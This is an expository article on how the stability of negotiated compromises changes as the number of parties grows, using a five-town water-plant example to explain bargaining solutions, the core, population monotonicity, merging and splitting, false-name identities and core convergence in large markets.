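# Stability of negotiated compromises as the number of parties grows

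## What a compromise among many parties is and when it counts as stable

A negotiated compromise is an agreement that leaves everyone who signs it better off than no agreement would, although nobody gets the outcome they wanted most. Examples include trade treaties, fishing quotas, wage settlements and coalition governments. Economists and political scientists study compromises mainly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Touval (1989), in *Multilateral Negotiation*, observed that most research on negotiation had dealt with two sides. Real talks often have many more. In the 1970s, 35 states took part in the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, and more than 150 took part in the United Nations conference on the law of the sea.

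There is no single answer to whether compromises get harder to reach, or to keep, as the number of participants grows from two to dozens or hundreds, partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Stable" can refer to at least five different properties, and "more parties" to at least four different changes.

### Five towns and a water plant

In a hypothetical example, five towns, A to E, on a dry coast can jointly run a desalination plant that yields 100 units of value a year after costs. If they fail to agree, the plant stands idle and each town relies on its own wells, which are worth 4 units a year to it.

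Each town is a party, meaning any person, group, state, firm or AI system that has its own aims and whose choices affect the agreement. A town's disagreement point is what it gets without an agreement, which here is 4 units. The five disagreement points add up to 20, so the surplus, which is what the towns can gain together by agreeing, is 80. Each town would most like to get 84 by keeping the whole surplus and leaving the others at 4. An equal split is a compromise because it gives each town 20, which is more than 4 but less than 84. Many other splits are also compromises, such as 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10, so the towns can disagree about which one to adopt.

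A transfer is a payment, in money or another good, from one party to another as part of the agreement. If the pipes deliver 30 units' worth of water to A and 10 to E, a transfer of 10 from A to E restores the equal split. A coalition is any set of towns that can act together, and the grand coalition is all five.

An agreement is binding when an outside power or a mechanism enforces it, as a national court could for the towns. Where no such power exists, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, so each party must find it in its own interest to keep it. The distinction matters because, as Aumann (2005) explained in *War and Peace*, enforceable contracts let self-interested players reach outcomes they would otherwise never reach in a single encounter.

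The meaning of "self-enforcing" has been less clear than that of "binding". Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, had difficulty finding a commonly accepted definition in the standard literature. The economist Scott Barrett, who did most to popularise the term for environmental treaties, required a self-enforcing treaty to be individually rational, collectively rational and fair. A narrower definition requires only that parties benefit from complying, which is easier to check with numbers.

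### Five things "stable" can mean

Chander and Tulkens also complained that writers on treaties often leave open what is supposed to be stable, the group of signatories or the terms they signed. Models in which all countries are identical encourage the confusion, because their results come out as a single number, the count of signatories, with nothing about who gets what. Even with the terms fixed, there are five things to check:

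1. The parties reach the agreement at all.
2. No single party prefers to stay outside it.
3. No coalition prefers to leave it.
4. No party gains by breaking the terms later.
5. The agreement survives the arrival of new parties.

The equal split of 20 each can pass or fail on any of these, depending on facts about the plant.

A compromise can fail because the parties never reach it. Suppose that all five towns must sign, and that each mayor has promised the voters at least 25 units. The demands add up to 125 units but the plant yields only 100, so nobody signs, and the towns lose 80 units for every year of deadlock. Twenty units each would be acceptable terms, and no town already living under them would want to go back to the wells, but the towns never agree to them.

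In the basic example, a town that stays outside the agreement gets 4 instead of 20, so no town has a reason to. That changes if the towns' wells draw on a common aquifer and members of the plant stop pumping from it. If A, B, C and D run the plant without E, they get 18 each, while E has the aquifer to itself and draws 22 units, more than the 20 it would get by joining. This is free-riding, which means enjoying the benefits of an agreement while staying outside it or not contributing.

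That verdict assumes, as much of the treaty literature does, that the other four carry on. Chander and Tulkens assume instead that when one party leaves, the rest also stop cooperating and each pursues its own interest. E would then be back at 4 units and would prefer to stay in. But by breaking up, the other four would each fall from 18 units to 4, a loss of 14 in the first year, to regain the 2 units a year that E's membership is worth to each of them. Even if E returned after one year, they would need seven more to recover the loss. Barrett thought such threats were not credible. Chander and Tulkens answer that the threat is rational for farsighted parties when the one leaving matters a lot to the whole, but concede that tolerating the departure may be rational when its role is small. With these numbers, E's role looks too small to justify the threat. The others would have a much better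 case for it if they each lost 10 units a year from E's absence instead of 2.

Setting the aquifer aside, suppose that A, B and C lie close enough together to build a smaller plant of their own, which would yield 66 units, or 22 each. No town can do better than the equal split of 20 by leaving alone, but these three can by leaving together. If D and E each give up 3 units, and A, B and C each receive 2, the terms become 22, 22, 22, 17 and 17. The three can then no longer gain by leaving, and D and E are still far above 4. In game theory, the core consists of all terms under which no set of parties can make every one of its members better off by leaving.

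Breaking an agreement differs from never joining it. Chander and Tulkens doubt that a party that signs and then fails to comply should be called a free-rider, as some writers do, because it is breaching an agreement it adhered to. Suppose that B has signed for 20 units a year and could, by opening a valve at night, take 50 in one year. It would gain 30 units that year, but the other towns would then shut it out for good, and it would lose 16 units in every later year. B's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values next period's payoff relative to this period's. The present value of its future losses is 16δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the gain of 30 when δ is above about 0.65. At δ = 0.9 the losses come to 144, so B complies, while at δ = 0.5 they come to only 16, so it opens the valve.

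The condition is stricter in Aumann's example. One of two players can take 100 instead of 10, leaving the other with 1, and the victim can respond by reducing both players' incomes to zero in every later round. The cheat gains 90 once and loses 10 in each of those rounds, so the agreement holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9.

By a result called the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome in which nobody gets less than they could guarantee for themselves. Our towns could sustain 20 each in this way, but they could also sustain 80 for E and 5 for each of the others. Although no town would gain by breaking the second agreement alone, A, B and C would gain by breaking it together, because they get 15 between them under it and could have 66. Aumann proved in 1959 that if one also rules out profitable breaches by whole groups, the outcomes that patient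 players can sustain are exactly those in the core.

Finally, a newcomer can make a stable compromise unstable. Suppose the smaller plant yields 57, or 19 each for A, B and C, so that with five towns nobody has a reason to give up 20. Then a sixth town, F, is founded on the coast. It contributes nothing to the plant, but the charter promises every town on the coast an equal share. Each share drops to 16.7, and A, B and C now prefer their own plant. A compromise still exists (19 each for A, B and C and about 14.3 each for D, E and F), but the towns have to negotiate it again, and D and E will be unhappy with their smaller shares.

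### Four things "more parties" can mean

F brought no resources but had a claim. Other newcomers might bring resources, have to give their consent, or be able to wreck something, and each of these would change the problem in a different way. The table shows each change separately as the number of towns rises. Its last two rows assume, purely for illustration, that each town independently has a 95% chance of signing and a 1% chance per year of wrecking the plant's sea intake.

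| Number of towns | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share when the plant always yields 100 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal share when each town adds 20 units | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that every town signs | 77% | 60% | 28% | 0.6% |
| Chance that at least one town wrecks the intake in a year | 5% | 10% | 22% | 63% |

With a fixed stock, growth eventually removes the reason to agree. At 25 towns, an equal share is worth exactly what a town's own wells give it, so agreeing brings no gain. If each newcomer adds 20 units, growth does no harm, and if each adds 25, the older members gain from every arrival. *Type of Goods and Collective Action* summarises the economist Mancur Olson's theory of group size, which is built on this contrast. In that theory, groups try to stay as small as possible when members use up the good, and try to recruit when newcomers can help to cover the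 cost of something everyone enjoys.

Olson is better known for arguing that larger groups may be worse than small ones at furthering their own interests. Esteban and Ray (2017), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that lobby against one another for a prize and found that this thesis depends on how fast costs rise with effort. If each member's cost rises with the square of their effort, or faster, larger groups are more effective even when the prize is purely private and members must divide it. With squared costs, for example, one member who puts in 10 units of effort bears a cost of 100, while ten members who put in 1 unit each bear a total cost of 10. When costs rise more slowly, larger groups are still more effective if the prize is public enough, meaning that one member's enjoyment of it takes little from another's.

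The third row is about consents and does not depend on the amount of water. If each town has a 95% chance of consenting, an agreement that needs 35 signatures has a 17% chance. This calculation treats consent as random, but real parties can bargain over it. The others can win over a reluctant town with a transfer, and a willing town can pretend to be reluctant in order to get one. Economists call this holding out, which means refusing consent to an agreement one would gain from in order to get better terms. Touval describes an example from the end of the European security conference in 1975, when Romania, Malta and Turkey withheld their consent to the final text and the conference could not close until the other states had accepted their proposals.

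In the last row no signature is involved, because any town can cause the damage by itself, and it need not be hostile. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some far-reaching step alone. If each follows its own judgment, somebody takes the step more often than is good for the group. A mistake by the most optimistic agent is enough, and a larger group will tend to contain a more extreme optimist. The EA Forum's reference article *Unilateralist’s curse* gives as examples the introduction of rabbits to Australia and the possibility that one country might try to cool the climate by itself.

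The claim that compromise gets harder as the number of parties grows therefore means little unless we specify what is growing. It is false for the second row of the table. It holds for the other three, but for unrelated reasons, so a remedy for one may not help the others. For example, a rule that lets 80 of 100 towns decide would make compromise much easier in the third row but would not increase the water supply.

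The counts can also move in opposite directions. Touval notes that negotiators invite some parties because a solution needs their contribution, and others because they might spoil it if left out. Inviting a spoiler removes one outsider who could do damage but, if everyone must agree, adds one more party whose consent is needed. Before the 1954 Geneva conference on Indochina, the United States did not recognise the People's Republic of China, yet it accepted that no effective agreement was possible unless China took part. After much haggling over who should attend, the conference had nine participants.

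### An old intuition and its missing theory

Touval argued that adding parties makes agreement harder in some ways and easier in others. Each participant has interests to accommodate, so conflicts of interest become more likely as participants are added, and the number of messages grows. Five towns have 10 pairs that might need to talk, and 35 states have 595. But states also form blocs, and the law of the sea talks ran largely through a handful of them. More parties also make circular trades possible, in which A gives something to B, B to C, and C to A, even when no two of them could make a deal on their own.

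For a long time the intuition had little theory behind it. In the 1960s the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assumed that the costs of reaching a decision rise with the size of the group and with the number of consents it needs. Half a century later, in *Internalizing the Climate Externality* (2015), the climate economist Martin Weitzman wrote that one could try to argue that the costs of making a deal rise at least in proportion to the number of parties. He used the idea to support a related claim, that countries would find it easier to negotiate one carbon price than a separate emissions cap for each country. He called that claim a "plausible conjecture" that he could not defend rigorously. In *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), he said only that the costs rise with the number of parties.

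In the introduction to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) quote Weitzman's remark and his admission that nobody had formalised it. The standard models contradicted it. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) point out in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* that when everyone knows what everyone else wants and delay only wastes value, those models predict immediate agreement whatever the number of parties. The proposer offers each of the others just as much as waiting would be worth to them, and they accept. Miettinen and Vanberg get a different result for unanimous decisions by letting the parties commit themselves to positions before the talks begin.

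More than thirty years before Miettinen and Vanberg's theorem, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved one that supports the old intuition that larger groups find it harder to agree. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each party alone knows how much it stands to gain or lose. If these private values are independent, the probability that the group approves a worthwhile project goes to zero as the group grows. A party that stands to gain has a reason to understate its gain so that it pays less, and in a large group its own understatement is unlikely to stop the project. Both theorems, however, concern groups in which every additional party has a veto.

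## How shares change when parties join, merge or split

An extra party whose consent the others need will want part of the surplus in return. How much it gets and whose shares shrink as a result depend on the rule the parties use to choose among the many available compromises.

### Two rules for choosing a compromise

Two rules dominate the theory. Both use each party's gain, which is what it gets above its disagreement point. The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the feasible agreement with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), where uᵢ is what party i gets and dᵢ is its disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which dates from 1975, gives every party the same fraction of its best feasible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's best feasible gain is the most it could gain without any other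 party falling below its own disagreement point.

For the five towns with the water plant, each town's best possible gain is 80, and the largest fraction of that gain that all five can get at once is one fifth, so each gains 16 and ends up with 20. The product of gains is also largest when each town gains 16. If A's wells were worth 14 instead of 4, the surplus would shrink to 70 and both rules would give each town a gain of 14, leaving A with 28 and the others with 18 each. The two rules agree whenever parties can transfer money to one another without loss and value it equally, and each of n parties then gains 1/n of the surplus. The rules can give different results when transfers are costly or when some combinations of gains are impossible.

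Nash derived his rule from four conditions, which Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, restates for n parties. First, the agreement wastes no possible gain. Second, parties in identical positions get identical gains. Third, the units used to measure a party's gains do not affect the outcome (scale invariance). Fourth, if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the rule still selects it (independence of irrelevant alternatives). The fourth condition is the contested one, because losing an option that favoured one party might weaken that party's bargaining position. According to Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Nash himself had some misgivings about it.

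Nash stated his result only for two parties. Lensberg presumes that this was because three or more parties can form coalitions, which the model leaves out. In the n-party version, nothing happens unless everyone agrees. Ray and Vohra (2025) note that the formula extends easily to any number of parties, but that there is still no widely applicable account of how a group divides a surplus when some of its members could act together without the rest.

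The Nash solution also has some support as a prediction. In *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space*, Kultti and Vartiainen (2009) model n parties who take turns making offers around a circle. If anyone refuses an offer, the next party makes one after a short delay. With three or more parties such games have very many equilibria, so Kultti and Vartiainen consider only those in which past rounds do not affect behaviour. As the delay shrinks, all of these equilibria approach the Nash solution, provided that the frontier of feasible gains is smooth.

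When the frontier has kinks, the result can fail. In one counterexample, parties 1 and 2 divide one unit. Party 3 can veto a deal, but has no stake in the split because it can have a unit of its own however the other two divide theirs. The Nash solution gives parties 1 and 2 half each, but the bargaining leads to 1/3 for party 1 and 2/3 for party 2. Party 2 gets more only because of the order of turns. It can refuse an offer from party 1 and make its own immediately, whereas party 1, after refusing an offer from party 2, has to wait until party 3 has had its turn.

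### A newcomer with a claim on the same resources

The sixth town, F, arrived with a claim and no resources. The economist William Thomson studied such arrivals in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), and he and Terje Lensberg built a general theory around them in *Axiomatic Theory of Bargaining with a Variable Number of Agents* (1989). Their condition for arrivals, population monotonicity, is that no incumbent may gain when a newcomer claims a share of the same resources. If supporting the newcomer requires sacrifices, the incumbents share them.

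The Nash solution violates this condition in the following example. Two parties can reach any gains that sum to 2, and both rules give them 1 each. When a third party arrives, the feasible gains become all mixtures of (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 1), and anything below them. The first two parties can still split 2 in any way if the newcomer gets nothing. But the newcomer can gain only through the third option, which gives party 1 more than party 2.

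Suppose the newcomer gets c. The incumbents still share 2, and party 1 must get at least 1.5c. They can keep their equal split as long as c is at most 2/3, and the product of the three gains is then at most 2/3. If c is larger, party 1 has to get more than party 2, and the product becomes 1.5c × (2 − 1.5c) × c. This peaks at about 0.79, when c = 8/9, so the Nash solution is (4/3, 2/3, 8/9). The newcomer's arrival therefore increases party 1's gain by a third and reduces party 2's by the same amount.

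For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the parties' best feasible gains are 2, 2 and 1, and the largest fraction of these that all three can get at once is one half. The result is (1, 1, 1/2), so both incumbents keep the gain of 1 they had before. The newcomer could have had 2/3 without reducing the incumbents' gains, so a sixth of a unit is left unused. The table also includes the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone the largest possible equal gain, and the leximin solution, which raises the lowest gain as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

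| Rule | Party 1 | Party 2 | Newcomer | Possible gain left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four, before the arrival | 1 | 1 | – | none |
| Nash | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 | none |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 for the newcomer |
| Egalitarian | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 for party 1 |
| Leximin | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |

In this example, the two rules under which no incumbent ever profits are also the two that waste something. Thomson and Lensberg proved that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies population monotonicity, symmetry, scale invariance, continuity (similar problems get similar answers) and weak efficiency (no alternative is better for everyone). Their chapter *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) explains that if independence of irrelevant alternatives replaces scale invariance, only the egalitarian solution remains.

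Thomson (2009), in *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, concedes that newcomers often bring resources with them, and defends the fixed-resource case only as a revealing test of the rules. That case does closely fit some real problems, such as a bankrupt firm whose creditors keep turning up. Harless (2017), in *Wary of the worst*, found that the constrained equal awards rule guarantees the most to the original claimants, whoever may arrive later. This rule gives everyone the same amount, but never more than their claim. If 80 units are divided between claims of 30 and 60, the claimants get 30 and 50. If a third person then claims 90, all three get 26.7. Under proportional sharing, the first two would be left with 13.3 and 26.7, and a larger new claim would reduce their shares further. When the arriving claimants must be protected as well, Harless arrives at the Talmud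 rule instead.

### Partners who leave with their shares

Parties can also leave while an agreement is being carried out. Lensberg describes a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who can build a house for a fixed sum and let an arbiter divide the money. The bricklayer builds the walls, takes the agreed share and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start without a larger share of the remaining money. If applying the arbiter's rule again to the remaining two would give the carpenter more, the original division was unstable from the start.

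Multilateral stability requires that if some parties leave with their agreed shares, the same rule applied to those who remain gives them what they already had, so they have no reason to renegotiate. The economist John Harsanyi used a version for pairs in 1959. Lensberg proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies multilateral stability, leaves no possible joint gain unused, does not depend on the parties' names and is scale-invariant. The proof does not require independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that critics disliked.

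The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails this test in the three-party example. Suppose party 1 takes its 1 unit and leaves. With that unit secured, party 2 and the newcomer could each get at most 1, and the largest equal fraction of that maximum gives them 0.8 each. The newcomer can therefore use the rule to demand an increase from 0.5 to 0.8, at party 2's expense. The Nash division of 4/3, 2/3 and 8/9 stays the same after any such departure.

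Lensberg's proof depends on an unlimited supply of potential parties. It starts from a lopsided two-party problem in which the Nash solution gives equal gains, and adds parties who take the same positions in rotation, so that everyone's situation in the enlarged problem is identical. Symmetry then requires equal gains for all, and stability implies that the original pair must also gain equally in the two-party problem. With only one added party, the construction can give the pair new options. In the worst case, the excess is proportional to 1/(n − 1), so it shrinks as n grows. With a finite population, other rules also pass the test, but Lensberg excludes them by requiring continuity, which works if there are at least three potential parties.

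Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, reached the same rule by modeling the parties' tactics. In their model, n parties hold n − 1 two-party sessions. After each session, one party leaves with an agreed share and the other goes on to the next. The game has a single equilibrium, which tends to the Nash solution as the discount factor approaches 1.

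No rule can therefore have every desirable property. The only rule that wastes nothing, does not depend on names or units, and is stable when parties leave is the Nash solution, and under it an incumbent can gain from an arrival. Which property matters more depends on the agreement. Stability seems more important for a construction contract, where people finish their part and leave. For a treaty that expects new members, it may be more useful to ensure that no incumbent can gain from an accession while another loses.

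### Newcomers who bring something

When newcomers add to what the group can produce, one can require the stronger condition that nobody loses when the group grows. *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility* (Sprumont, 1990) introduced this idea. Such a scheme is a table showing how the members of every possible coalition would divide what it can produce, with no member's payoff falling when the coalition gains members. If the founding charter includes such a table, no existing member has a reason to keep anyone out.

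Shares can be set so that no party loses when another joins if each party always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. The parties are placed in a fixed order, and each receives what it adds to those ahead of it. When a newcomer takes a place in the order, those ahead receive the same as before and those behind receive at least as much. Such schemes also exist for some practical cost-sharing problems. *Minimum cost spanning tree games and population monotonic allocation schemes* (2004) contains an algorithm that finds one for every problem of connecting users to a common source by the cheapest network, such as connecting several towns to one water main.

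Ordinary markets are the main exception. Suppose parties 1 and 3 each own a left glove, parties 2 and 4 each own a right glove, and a pair is worth 1 unit. Parties 1 and 2 can share one unit. If party 3 joins them, they still have only one pair to sell, and since neither 1 nor 2 may lose, 3 gets nothing. Party 3 also may not lose when 1 joins the coalition of 2 and 3, so 3 must get nothing in that smaller coalition, and 2 gets the whole unit. But the same argument, starting from 3 and 4 and adding 2, shows that 3 gets the whole unit in the coalition of 2 and 3. Both cannot be true, so no scheme exists. According to Izquierdo, Montes and Rafels, *Population Lorenz-Monotonic Allocation Schemes for TU-games* (2024), Sprumont proved this for every market with at least two buyers and two sellers in which every buyer and seller could gain from trading with each other.

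Sprumont also identified all the cases in which a scheme exists. *A Dual Description of the Class of Games with a Population Monotonic Allocation Scheme* (Norde and Reijnierse, 2000) restates the result as a requirement that, apart from fixed costs that fall on single parties, the total must break down into separate pieces of value, each of which depends on one indispensable party. Giving each piece to that party produces a scheme. The glove market has no such breakdown because each owner has a substitute.

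Norde and Reijnierse turned this into a test. One of their inequalities compares two work schedules for four parties. In the first, parties 1 and 2 work together for an hour, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4. In the second, 1, 2 and 3 work together for an hour, then 2, 3 and 4. Each party works the same number of hours in both schedules, but in larger groups in the second, so a scheme can exist only if the total does not fall. In the glove example, it falls from 3 to 2. A complete test for four parties requires 60 such inequalities.

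A group can therefore grow without harming any member when the parties complement one another. When newcomers compete with existing members, as a third glove owner does, someone may have to lose even though the group produces more in total.

### When merging or splitting pays

Parties can change the number of bargainers, for example when two firms send one negotiator or one firm splits into two. Harsanyi noticed in 1977 that, under the Nash solution, parties gain by splitting and lose by merging. Three equal parties who must all agree get 1/3 of the surplus each. If two of them merge and bargain as one, their combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a result known as the joint-bargaining paradox.

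Larger mergers can reduce their members' joint share much more. If m of n equal parties merge and the others stay separate, the joint share of the m falls from m/n to 1/(n − m + 1). When five out of ten merge, for example, their joint share falls from a half to a sixth. Splitting can raise a share in the same way. If one of two parties splits into nine, its share rises from a half to nine tenths. If both split into nine, each side again has a half, but a compromise then needs eighteen consents instead of two.

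The arithmetic applies to what theorists call pure bargaining, where nothing happens without everyone's consent, so it need not contradict the everyday experience that workers get more by forming unions. In pure bargaining each party has a veto, and two parties who merge have one veto instead of two. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (2001), found that forming a group did not pay in pure bargaining, though it could elsewhere, even when they modelled the group as an institution with preferences built up from those of its members. Their *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* gives the example of cable operators that negotiate with broadcasters in two separate markets and can increase their bargaining power by combining.

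*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) gives an example that explains the difference. Skill *a* produces 1 unit when combined with either *b* or *c*, like an employer who needs one of two equally good workers. If three people hold the skills, the only division in the core gives everything to the owner of *a*, who could otherwise drop whichever worker was being paid and hire the other for less. If the owners of *b* and *c* act as one, the owner of *a* cannot do without them, and two standard rules that gave the workers nothing before now give them half. Merging helps the workers here because they are substitutes, whereas splitting helps in the three-way split above because every party is indispensable.

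One way to fix this in pure bargaining is to weight groups by their size. The weighted Nash solution maximizes the product of the groups' gains, each raised to the power of the group's weight. If a merged pair has weight 2 and the third party has weight 1, they get 2/3 and 1/3, as they did before the merger. Lensberg's analysis shows that weighted Nash solutions also remain stable when parties leave. But the weight has to be exactly proportional to membership. If it rises more slowly than the number of members, groups still gain by splitting, and if it rises faster, they gain by merging.

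The repair has two drawbacks. It gives up equal treatment of bargainers, so a union of a thousand members facing one employer would get 1,000/1,001 of the surplus, whatever the employer contributes. It also requires someone to decide who counts as a member and verify the count, since a group could still gain by inflating its membership, though not by splitting. The count would be hardest to trust if members could copy themselves, as digital minds might.

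### False identities

On the internet, a party can split by opening more accounts, without changing anything else. Yokoo and colleagues studied how this affects rules for dividing a joint profit, such as the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could arrive. Suppose a project worth 1 unit needs skills *a*, *b* and *c*. One person has *a* and another has *b* and *c*. The project needs both people, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If the second person registers as two people with one skill each, the project appears to need three people, who get 1/3 each, so the second person collects 2/3.

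Changing the formula does not help much. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no rule can give equal shares to participants whose contributions are interchangeable, distribute the whole value, and make false names unprofitable. The example proves this because the first two requirements force shares of 1/2 with two names and 1/3 with three, which make the false name profitable.

One solution is to assign shares to skills instead of people. If skills *a*, *b* and *c* get 1/3 each, neither false names nor secret mergers change anyone's total. But participants may gain by hiding skills. In the example where *a* needs only one of *b* and *c*, the Shapley value over skills gives 2/3 to *a* and 1/6 to each of the others, so a person with both *b* and *c* gets 1/3. By hiding *c*, that person makes *b* seem indispensable and gets 1/2.

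Yokoo and colleagues therefore define the anonymity-proof core, which pays each skill according to a division in the core and requires that nobody gain by hiding a skill. In the same example, giving everything to *a* meets both conditions. With four skills, however, sometimes no rule can meet both, even though every set of skills taken separately has a non-empty core. A relaxed version always exists and still deters false names, mergers and hiding, but some groups may then do better by leaving. All of this assumes that nobody can falsely claim a skill, because the work would expose them, a check that is missing when weights are based on headcount.

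Yokoo and colleagues suggest that computational difficulty could be another defence against false-name splits. Under the Shapley value, deciding whether such a split would raise a party's total share is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of skills grows. But this result concerns the hardest cases, and the three-skill fraud can be worked out by hand in a minute.

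## Whether a group can do better by leaving

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules measure each town's share against what it would get if there were no agreement. Groups of towns may have better alternatives than that, such as the smaller plant that A, B and C could build. Terms are in the core only if no group can do better by leaving. Whether the core is empty depends mostly on what a group can take with it when it leaves, even though the number of groups that could leave rises from 31 with five towns to more than a billion with thirty.

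### An exact definition and a test

Let N be the set of all n parties, v(S) the amount that the members of coalition S can make on their own, and xᵢ the share of party i. A division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

- The shares of all n parties add up to v(N), what they make together.
- For every coalition S, the shares of its members add up to at least v(S).

Even when cooperation always increases output, there may be no way to divide the output that leaves no group better off leaving. In an example from *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015), three parties make nothing alone, any two make 3/4, and all three make 1. For no pair to gain by leaving, each of the three pairs must get at least 3/4. Adding up these conditions counts every party twice, so the total would have to be at least 9/8. The parties have only 1, so the core is empty.

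In the 1960s the mathematicians Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently turned this kind of addition into a complete test. Imagine that parties can divide a year of work among several coalitions, and let λ_S be the fraction of the year for which coalition S operates. The core is non-empty if and only if

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every choice of non-negative fractions such that, for each party, the fractions of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. In words, no part-time schedule may produce more than everyone makes by working together all year. In the three-party example, each pair can operate for half the year, which produces 3 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 9/8.

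The condition is necessary because a division in the core must give every coalition at least what it makes, in every schedule. It is also sufficient because, by the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition equals the largest output of any schedule. If no schedule produces more than v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition.

### Groups of four and groups of five

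The test is much simpler when the parties are identical, so that a coalition's output depends only on its size. If f(s) is the output of a coalition of s parties, the core is non-empty exactly when no smaller group produces more per head than all n parties together, meaning f(s)/s never exceeds f(n)/n. When this condition holds, the equal split is in the core. Otherwise, some group size s produces more per head. Under any division, the s parties with the smallest shares get at most s × f(n)/n between them, which is less than the f(s) they could produce by leaving.

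Suppose a group of four makes 40 units, a group of five makes 45, and smaller groups make nothing. Larger sets of parties can split into groups and add up their outputs. A group of four makes 10 units per head, the most possible, so the core is non-empty only if all n parties together can make 10n.

| Parties | Most they can make | Needed for a core | Shortfall | Shortfall per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
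| 5 | 45 | 50 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 45 | 70 | 25 | 3.57 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 1.82 |
| 41 | 405 | 410 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 43 | 415 | 430 | 15 | 0.35 |
| 401 | 4,005 | 4,010 | 5 | 0.01 |

With five parties, any four can leave the fifth behind, and some set of four would always gain by doing so. Eight parties form two groups of four, in which each party gets 10 units and none can do better. Forty-one parties have to form nine groups of four and one group of five, and the group of five leaves a shortfall of 5 units. Any number of parties from twelve up can be divided into groups of four and five, with at most three groups of five, so the shortfall never exceeds 15 units.

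However large n gets, the exact core is therefore non-empty when n is a multiple of four and empty for every other n from five up. But with 41 parties, an equal split pays 9.88 each, and four parties who leave gain only 0.12 each. If organising a departure costs each of them more than that, nobody leaves.

Game theorists express this with the ε-core, the set of divisions under which no coalition can gain more than a small amount ε per member by leaving. Wooders (1983), in *The Epsilon Core of a Large Replica Game*, proved under quite general conditions that for any ε above zero, the ε-core is non-empty once the game contains enough copies of its original parties. *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies* requires that separate groups lose nothing by joining and, roughly, that gains per head have a ceiling. The result applies to economies with local public goods and to some in which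 one party's activity affects others.

Both results require many parties of relatively few types. Thousands of similar firms may fit that description, but two hundred states as different as China and Tuvalu fit it badly, because a coalition that loses China cannot replace it with another state of the same type.

### Why the core shrinks in a large market

As the number of parties grows, fewer divisions are also stable. Suppose well owners and field owners grow crops together, and *a* wells and *b* fields yield 100 × √(ab) units a year. One well and one field yield 100 units. Neither owner can produce anything alone, so every division of the 100 units is in the core, including one that gives the well owner 99.

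If a second, identical well owner and a second field owner join, the four together make 200 units. If each well owner asks for 60, each field owner gets 40. But one well and two fields yield 141.4 units, and their owners get only 60 + 40 + 40 = 140, so those three can leave and all gain. To keep any group from gaining by leaving, each well owner's share must lie between 41.4 and 58.6 with two owners of each kind, between 48.7 and 51.3 with ten of each, and between 49.9 and 50.1 with a hundred of each. The only share that remains stable however many pairs of owners are added is 50, which is also what one more well adds to the output of a large economy and what its owner would earn in a competitive market.

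The economist Francis Edgeworth had this idea in 1881. The HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture* quotes his plan of "continually introducing into the field additional competitors" and observing what happens. According to Lopes and Turchick, Edgeworth offered a proof for two goods and two types of people, and Herbert Scarf and Gerard Debreu extended it to any finite number of both in the early 1960s. The Debreu-Scarf theorem concerns an economy that grows by replication, so that two buyers and three sellers become four and six, then six and nine. As Starr (2010) states it, identical people must get identical bundles in the core, and any allocation that stays in the core at every size is a competitive equilibrium. Cheng (1981), in *What is the Normal Rate of Convergence of the Core?*, found that in smooth economies the gap between core and market allocations normally shrinks in inverse proportion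 to the number of people. With the wells and fields, too, ten times as many owners make the range about a tenth as wide.

A large market therefore leaves little to negotiate. Terms close to market prices hold, but a compromise that pays the field owners 60 because they are poorer will not last unless something prevents the well owners from leaving with a few of the field owners. The theorem assumes that people prefer mixtures to extremes, that everyone starts with some of every good, and that everyone knows what is on offer. The last assumption matters a good deal, because convergence can fail when people have private information, as Serrano, Vohra and Volij showed in *On the Failure of Core Convergence in Economies with Asymmetric Information*.

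### Dividing money by majority vote

Majority rule behaves very differently because a majority that changes the terms can take everyone's money, whereas a well owner who leaves takes only one well.

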